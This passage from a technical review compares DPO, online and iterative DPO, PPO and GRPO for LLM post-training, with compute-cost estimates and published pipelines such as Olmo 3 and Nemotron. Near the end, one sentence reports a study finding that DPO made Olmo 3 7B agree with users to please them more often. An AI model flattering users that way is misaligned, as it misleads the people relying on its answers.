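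Fresh responses can help even as a small part of an offline dataset. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their UltraFeedback data with pairs whose rejected response came from the model itself. With good preferred responses, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, which is 2.9 points above their best fully offline mixture. With poor preferred responses, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. Sampling for a tenth of the prompts takes little compute, so this is probably the first thing to try, but like SFT, it depends on having good responses to imitate.

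### Where iterative DPO still trails PPO

DPO with freshly sampled responses does not always match RLHF. In its SafeRLHF experiment, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* also tested iterative DPO, starting from the model with extra SFT on safe responses. In each round, the latest model generated new responses and a learned reward model labelled them. The latest model became the reference for the next round.

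| Training after the extra SFT | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 99.9% | −3.26 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Two rounds of iterative DPO were enough to match PPO's safety rate. The next two added only 0.2 points, although a separate harm score continued to improve. Helpfulness barely changed over the four rounds, ending below ordinary DPO's and 7.4 points below PPO's. The same pattern appeared with the first Llama model, where iterative DPO had a safety rate of 100% and a helpfulness score of −2.79, compared with 98.6% and 0.66 for PPO.

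The paper doesn't explain the low helpfulness. Replacing the reference model each round lets the policy drift further from the SFT model, but this can't be the main cause, because nearly all of the drop came in the first round. PPO also learned from a reward model, so learned labels alone don't explain it either. A developer who looked only at safety would wrongly conclude that iterative DPO had caught up with PPO.

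Extra SFT raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points, and one round of DPO on fresh responses instead of the original pairs raised it by another 14.9. The team never ran iterative DPO from the model without the extra SFT, so it is unknown whether fresh sampling could have replaced those SFT examples or only added to their effect.

In dialogue, DPO scored a reward of 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. With GPT-4 as judge, PPO won 36 of 100 comparisons against iterative DPO, lost 28 and tied 36, a difference that could easily be chance. On code, iterative DPO did worse than SFT alone.

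*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (February 2026) reports results more favourable to online direct methods. It fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled the sampled responses, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. Averaged over the three tasks, the win rates were 75.5% for offline DPO, 83.6% for online DPO, 78.8% for PPO and 85.2% for GRPO. Online versions of IPO and SLiC scored 83.1% and 84.6%, so the choice of direct loss mattered much less than the fresh responses.

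Online DPO outperformed PPO but trained for longer. The online direct methods ran for five epochs on every task, while the reinforcement learning methods ran for one epoch on summarisation and two on the others. The large judge took about ten times as many operations to read each response as a judge of the policy's size would. If online DPO sampled two responses per prompt, its training took roughly three to six times as many operations as PPO's and 1.3 to 2.5 times as many as GRPO's.

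PPO may also have performed below its potential. The team found it sensitive to its settings and used a value model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment suggests that online DPO can perform about as well as good reinforcement learning, but doesn't show that it costs less.

### The cost of fresh responses compared with SFT data

In the worked example, replacing offline DPO with one round of online DPO raises the cost of the whole pipeline. The figures below cover 60,000 prompts and include SFT and any reward model the method needs.

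| Pipeline | Training compute ($10^{18}$ FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 17.28 |
| RLHF, one PPO pass | 24.96 |
| Online DPO, 2 responses per prompt | 26.88 |
| Online DPO, 8 responses per prompt | 38.40 |
| RLHF, four PPO passes | 42.24 |

Online DPO with two responses per prompt takes 8% more compute than RLHF with one PPO pass, partly because PPO needs only one response per prompt. It takes 36% less than RLHF with four passes. The compute it adds to offline DPO is enough to train the model on 200,000 more SFT examples, or 440,000 if each prompt has eight responses. Each further round with two responses takes as much compute as training on another 240,000 examples.

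Slow generation raises these costs. Switching to online DPO costs about \$400 with two responses and \$1,400 with eight at the generation speed measured with Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner, using the same computing price as the earlier \$100 estimate. For \$400, a developer could instead buy 400 to 800 human-written demonstrations or about 140,000 synthetic ones.

Whether to buy more SFT data or a round of sampling depends on who would write the SFT data. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that direct methods gained little after 10,000 to 21,000 SFT examples. If people write the examples, even 1,000 probably cost more than a round of sampling. Having a language model write all 21,000 and then training on them costs about \$60 at the same computing price, so a developer using synthetic data should do that first and pay for sampling only if a gap remains. This comparison assumes that both would improve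 the model equally, which no experiment here has tested.

Measured times support the view that sampling responses takes more compute than training on them. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports 1.5 A100 GPU-hours for SFT on 10,000 examples and 2.0 for DPO on 10,000 pairs. The paper's own method, which builds its training data from the model's responses and checks them with several evaluators, took 6.4 hours for generation, 6.8 for scoring and only 0.6 for training. Generation and scoring together took as long as SFT on 88,000 examples would at the paper's rate. A developer can reuse such data to try several loss functions on the same starting model, which spreads the generation and scoring time over more runs.

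In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, a simple method that samples responses and fine-tunes on the best took 11.79 minutes per batch, only 16% less than PPO's 14.10 minutes. The paper gives no timing for online DPO, which probably saves a similarly small amount of time over PPO.

Fresh sampling would be far more expensive with human labels. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that one iterative method required 600,000 preference judgements and the paper's more efficient alternative required 320,000. At the prices that Raghavendra and colleagues report, 600,000 judgements would cost \$660 from GPT-4o and about \$400,000 from people. Fresh sampling is affordable only because a model does the judging, so its results depend on how well that model reflects human preferences.

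A weak policy may also gain nothing from its own samples. Li found that GRPO with a 0.5-billion-parameter model cost 46 times as much as the best offline methods without scoring higher. At 1.5 billion parameters, where GRPO did best, it took about six times as long as SFT. Online DPO has a similar limit when it learns from checked answers, because it needs at least one correct response to form a pair.

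### Generating and training at the same time

In a simple online system, the GPUs that train the policy sit idle while others generate responses, and those then sit idle during the update. Asynchronous training removes much of this idle time. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes how one group of GPUs generates the next batch while another trains on the previous one, and the two exchange weights and data at the end of each step. The policy therefore learns from responses that a slightly older version of it generated.

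Developers usually limit how old the responses may be. If $v(\theta)$ is the version number of the policy in training and $v(w)$ that of the model that wrote a response, *DORA* (2026) states the limit as

$$v(\theta) - v(w) \le L,$$

where the developer chooses $L$. With $L = 2$, the trainer discards or avoids any response from a model more than two versions behind.

The DPO loss doesn't depend on which model wrote a response, so it can use old responses without correction. Semi-online DPO can therefore refresh the model that generates responses only periodically, and between refreshes many machines can answer all the coming prompts in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation, but they don't report how much time the longer intervals saved.

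Reinforcement learning has more difficulty with old responses. PPO and GRPO weight each token by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that as responses age, a few of them receive very large weights and dominate the update, which makes training noisy. GRPO also cannot use a response until the whole group for that prompt is complete, so finished responses grow old while they wait for the slowest (*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

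Asynchronous training has worked despite these problems. *Part II* (2025), which describes a training system called ROLL Flash, reports that GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached about the same accuracy with and without asynchrony. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) found that a method designed to reuse old samples matched or beat GRPO on mathematics and code. Huang and colleagues reduce the learning rate when a few responses dominate, and report stable training even when the policy was 128 steps ahead of the model that generated the responses.

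Asynchrony therefore speeds up both online DPO and RLHF by reducing the time GPUs spend idle, though it doesn't reduce the number of operations. Offline DPO doesn't benefit because it generates nothing during training. In *Tulu 3*, PPO used 14 times as many node-hours as DPO. If asynchronous training doubled the speed of that PPO run on the same hardware, the ratio would fall to about 7, and the highest estimate of DPO's saving would fall from \$1,250 to roughly \$580. That saving would pay for about 580 to 1,160 extra human-written demonstrations at \$0.50 to \$1 each, instead of 1,250 to 2,500.

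## What published training pipelines use

Developers of openly documented models often use DPO and reinforcement learning together. Some recent pipelines use only one of the two, which allows a rough test of the claim about supervised data. Of the pipelines described here, those without DPO have the largest SFT sets.

### From DPO alone to DPO with reinforcement learning

DPO became popular a few months after it appeared. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert says that most supposedly aligned models at the time had only been through SFT, and that it took until autumn 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted much more research. The model list in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) shows that both were trained with SFT and then DPO, with no further training stage.

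Later pipelines added a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. The Allen Institute for AI used SFT, then DPO, then RLVR in *Tulu 3* and in its Olmo 2 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept that order in *Olmo 3* for both the Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models, which answer directly. Their last stage also uses a language model to score open-ended chat, so it partly resembles RLHF. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives a different order for another open model, Apertus 1.5 8B: SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage.

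Other developers use only one of the two methods. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with SFT and anchored preference optimization (APO), a direct method related to DPO, and used no reinforcement learning. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, the pipeline overviews in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) list SFT, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and then RLHF. They include no DPO stage and give no reason for leaving it out. Nvidia still buys preference data. For a later model, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes RLHF with newly collected preferences and a reward model that writes out its reasoning and was trained partly to keep that reasoning short.

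The table gives the amounts of data for pipelines with published figures, with InstructGPT for comparison.

| Model | SFT data | Direct method | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 13,000 prompts | None | PPO, 31,000 prompts |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | 2.27 million examples, 45.4 billion tokens | DPO, 150,000 pairs | 105,000 prompts |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) | 2.25 million examples, 45.2 billion tokens | DPO, 200,000 pairs | 105,000 prompts |
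| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B (2025) | 2.15 million examples, 3.4 billion tokens, after the Think SFT | DPO, 260,000 pairs | 172,000 prompts |
| SmolLM3 3B (2025) | 1.8 billion tokens | APO | None |
| Normative-framework model (2026) | 3.01 million examples | DPO, 195,000 examples | None |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | About 60 billion tokens in the first of two stages | None in the overview | Yes, plus distillation from several teacher models |
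| Qwen3-Nemotron-4B (2026) | About 14 million examples | None | 77,000 prompts |

The SmolLM3 figure comes from Weights & Biases, and the figure for the normative-framework model comes from *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026). The Nemotron 3 Ultra figure is the number of training sequences reported in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) multiplied by their length. Developers outside Nvidia made Qwen3-Nemotron-4B by training a small Qwen base model on Nvidia's public data, in the proportions Nvidia had reported (*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, 2026).

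### Why SFT sets have grown

The pipelines in the table that use DPO do not have unusually large SFT stages, as would be expected if DPO required them. Nemotron 3 Ultra used more SFT tokens than any Olmo 3 model, and Qwen3-Nemotron-4B used over four times as many SFT examples as the largest set used with DPO.

This comparison is weak evidence about cause. The developers had different budgets and goals, and the Olmo and Tülu models come from one institute, so their training methods were not chosen independently. A team may pick DPO because its software already supports it, or reinforcement learning because it has the GPUs. Few teams publish their failed runs, and leading companies disclose little about how they train their strongest models. The comparison counts against the idea that DPO requires unusually large SFT sets, but it can't show how much SFT data each method needs to reach the same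 quality.

The counts are also hard to compare. About 753,000 of the Olmo 3 Think examples are solutions to math problems, with up to 16 solutions per problem, so they may cover only about 47,000 different problems. Some supervised data falls outside the SFT stage. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B*, the model trained on 140 billion tokens of reasoning data before its SFT stage. Ettinger and colleagues likewise included instructions and reasoning examples in a late phase of pretraining.

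The contents of the SFT sets better explain their growth. In the Olmo 3 Think 7B set, about 72% of the examples teach mathematics, science or programming. In the Instruct set, those subjects, logic problems and tool use make up about 65%, including 228,000 examples of tool use. InstructGPT's training mostly taught the model to follow requests, which takes far fewer examples.

Ettinger and colleagues tested this mixture by adding up to 100,000 examples of one kind to a base set of 100,000 reasoning examples. Instructions with precise constraints raised the IFEval score from 35.7% to 70.4%, chat raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.0 to 38.5, and a set of verified problems raised MATH accuracy from 74.6% to 82.0%. All these gains appeared after SFT alone, so the extra data would have been useful even without DPO.

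Olmo 3 Think 7B was trained on 15 SFT examples for every preference pair, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues, who tested budgets of up to 20,000 examples, often got the best results from three pairs for every SFT example. The difference may arise because extra pairs stop helping sooner than extra SFT examples as budgets grow. When Ettinger and colleagues varied the number of pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and a logic-puzzle test peaked at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, and adding more either didn't help or lowered scores. Scores on a mathematics competition kept rising for longer. A team with millions of cheap synthetic examples may therefore benefit from using many more of them in SFT than in DPO.

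### What each stage adds

Ettinger and colleagues applied DPO and reinforcement learning to the same 7-billion-parameter Think model, separately and in sequence. The average in the table covers ten benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Training after SFT | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
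| DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO scored 0.8 points higher than reinforcement learning from the same starting model, so at this level of quality it needed no extra SFT data. The team's estimates of benchmark noise imply an error of about 0.2 points in each average, if the errors are independent, so noise probably doesn't explain the difference. But each row is a single training run, and another run might have given a different result.

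DPO used responses written by Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, while reinforcement learning used checks and a judge to score the model's own attempts. The reinforcement learning runs stopped after 1,000 steps. For these reasons, the experiment is a poor test of DPO against standard RLHF, though it is a good guide to what a developer might gain from each stage.

The same team tried replacing DPO with more SFT, which is close to what the claim recommends. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B had written the preferred response and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. This approach, called delta learning, needs no judge. Further SFT on the preferred responses lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9.

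In Pan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, another round of SFT on good responses helped a great deal, probably because their model started out weaker. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that their preferred responses were weaker than the examples their model had already learned from. They may be right, but Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, well above the model trained on its responses, so low quality isn't an obvious explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer in this position could not improve results by spending more on SFT data of this kind.

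Better preference pairs did help the Instruct model. Data from the previous Olmo generation raised a development model's average from 51.9 to 55.5. A newer pipeline with a better judge did no better at first, probably because both responses in each pair were now good. Including weaker models and always rejecting the worst response raised the average to 57.4, and combining these pairs with delta-learning pairs raised it to 60.4. The SFT model was the same throughout, so the gain of almost five points over the older data came from the choice of pairs.

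The final scores of the 32-billion-parameter models show how much the training stages differ in what they improve. Olmo 3.1 Think is Olmo 3 Think with a longer run of reinforcement learning.

| Model and stage | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SFT | 8.2 | 35.4 | 29.7 | 42.2 |
| Instruct, DPO | 23.3 | 49.6 | 36.3 | 69.7 |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 57.9 | 54.7 | 39.7 | 59.8 |
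| Think, SFT | 66.2 | 75.8 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| Think, DPO | 70.7 | 81.9 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 83.5 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| Think 3.1, longer reinforcement learning | 78.1 | 83.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 |

DPO improved chat scores more than reinforcement learning did for both models. Reinforcement learning produced the larger gains in mathematics for the Instruct model and in precise instruction following (IFBench) for the Think model. It also reversed some of DPO's gains. By the end of the longer run, the Think model's chat score had returned to its post-SFT level.

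The effect of DPO on programming depended on the size of the Instruct model. DPO raised the LiveCodeBench score by 14.2 points at 32 billion parameters but lowered it by 1.2 points at 7 billion, where reinforcement learning then added 10.7. DPO raised AIME 2025 scores by similar amounts at both sizes, so its benefit did not increase with model size on every benchmark.

Benchmark scores can also rise while a model gets worse in ways they don't measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B agreed with users to please them more than twice as often after DPO, and that the rate stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training on the judged pairs alone caused less of this sycophantic agreement than training on the delta-learning pairs alone.

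### The reasons developers give

The Olmo team cites cost and ease of use among its reasons for choosing DPO. In *Olmo 3*, an Interconnects post on the release, one of the model's developers calls the method "highly iterable, cheap, and stable", despite its critics. The team compared nine hand-made mixtures of prompts for DPO, but found that testing every combination of data and settings for reinforcement learning was too slow and expensive.

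Ettinger and colleagues also use DPO for reasons unrelated to cost, because it improves the model further once imitation has stopped helping and gives reinforcement learning a better model to start from. In their comparisons, starting from the DPO model never gave a worse final result than starting from the SFT model, although the results were often equal on skills that reinforcement learning targets directly.

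A DPO model that does worse on some tasks can still be the better starting point for reinforcement learning. For the Instruct models, the team removed chat pairs in which one response was more than 100 tokens longer than the other. The model then wrote shorter answers and did worse on mathematics, but informal testers nearly always preferred it. After reinforcement learning, it also scored higher than the wordier model, perhaps because more of its reasoning fit within the 8,000-token response limit.

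For SmolLM3, Weights & Biases describes APO as a more stable alternative to DPO. The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) reports that APO added 15 to 20 points over SFT on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. DPO added only 0.3 points on IFEval for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, whose SFT set already contained 137,000 examples of precise instructions. SFT and preference training can evidently teach some of the same things, and a large SFT set may leave less for preference training to teach.

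Limited compute sometimes cuts a training stage short. The *Tulu 3* team ended reinforcement learning on its 405-billion-parameter model early for lack of compute, although further training might still have helped. It had already dropped school mathematics problems from that stage because SFT and DPO had brought the model close to its limit on them.

### GPU time by stage

The compute used for reinforcement learning relative to SFT varies widely. The Olmo 3 figures below are the reported numbers of GPUs multiplied by the running times. The others come from *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), on a model for Indian languages, and *Glasseek* (2026), on a 9-billion-parameter search agent.

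| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 9,200 per run | At most 1,150 per run | 26,900 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Same | Same | 139,800 in total |
| Indic reasoning model | 17,205 | None | 763 |
| Glasseek | 240 | None | 1,536 |

Reinforcement learning took about 4% as many GPU-hours as SFT for the Indic model, but about 15 times as many as one SFT run for Olmo 3.1. Much of this difference comes from the number and length of the responses. Glasseek sampled only 12,800 responses, but each took about seven GPU-minutes. Olmo 3 Think 32B sampled 768,000 responses and, despite being a much larger model, took only about two GPU-minutes for each.

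DPO is much cheaper than reinforcement learning. *GAW-PO* (2026) puts one preference-training run on Olmo 3 7B, with about 209,000 pairs, at roughly 40 GPU-hours. That is \$80 at the \$2 an hour Ettinger and colleagues use, excluding the cost of writing the pairs. Better software has narrowed the gap. For Olmo 3 Think 7B, it cut one pass of reinforcement learning over the data from 14 days on nine nodes to seven days on five, or from about 24,200 GPU-hours to 6,700.

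These figures also give a break-even point for a real pipeline. Stopping after DPO and skipping the first reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think 32B would have saved the team about 26,900 GPU-hours. At the team's SFT speed, that is enough to train on 6.6 million more examples, nearly three times the existing set. If a model of the same size also had to write the examples, at the generation speed measured with NeMo-Aligner, the saving would cover about 2 million. The loss of IFEval and IFBench gains suggests that DPO could not easily have replaced the reinforcement learning stage.

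A larger base model would have been a poor substitute for the first reinforcement learning run. Pretraining took about 977,000 GPU-hours before its later phases, so a model only 3% larger would have added more than the 26,900 GPU-hours used for reinforcement learning. After the longer Olmo 3.1 run, reinforcement learning had used enough GPU-hours to pretrain a model about 14% larger. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, the same money would pay for a larger increase in model size, but none of these reports shows that the increase would improve the model as much.

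Developers use DPO on both small and large models. The Allen Institute has used it on models from 1 billion parameters, in Olmo 2, to 405 billion, in Tülu 3. The Olmo 3 team used almost the same SFT set for its 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Think models, rather than giving the smaller one much more supervised data to make up for its size.
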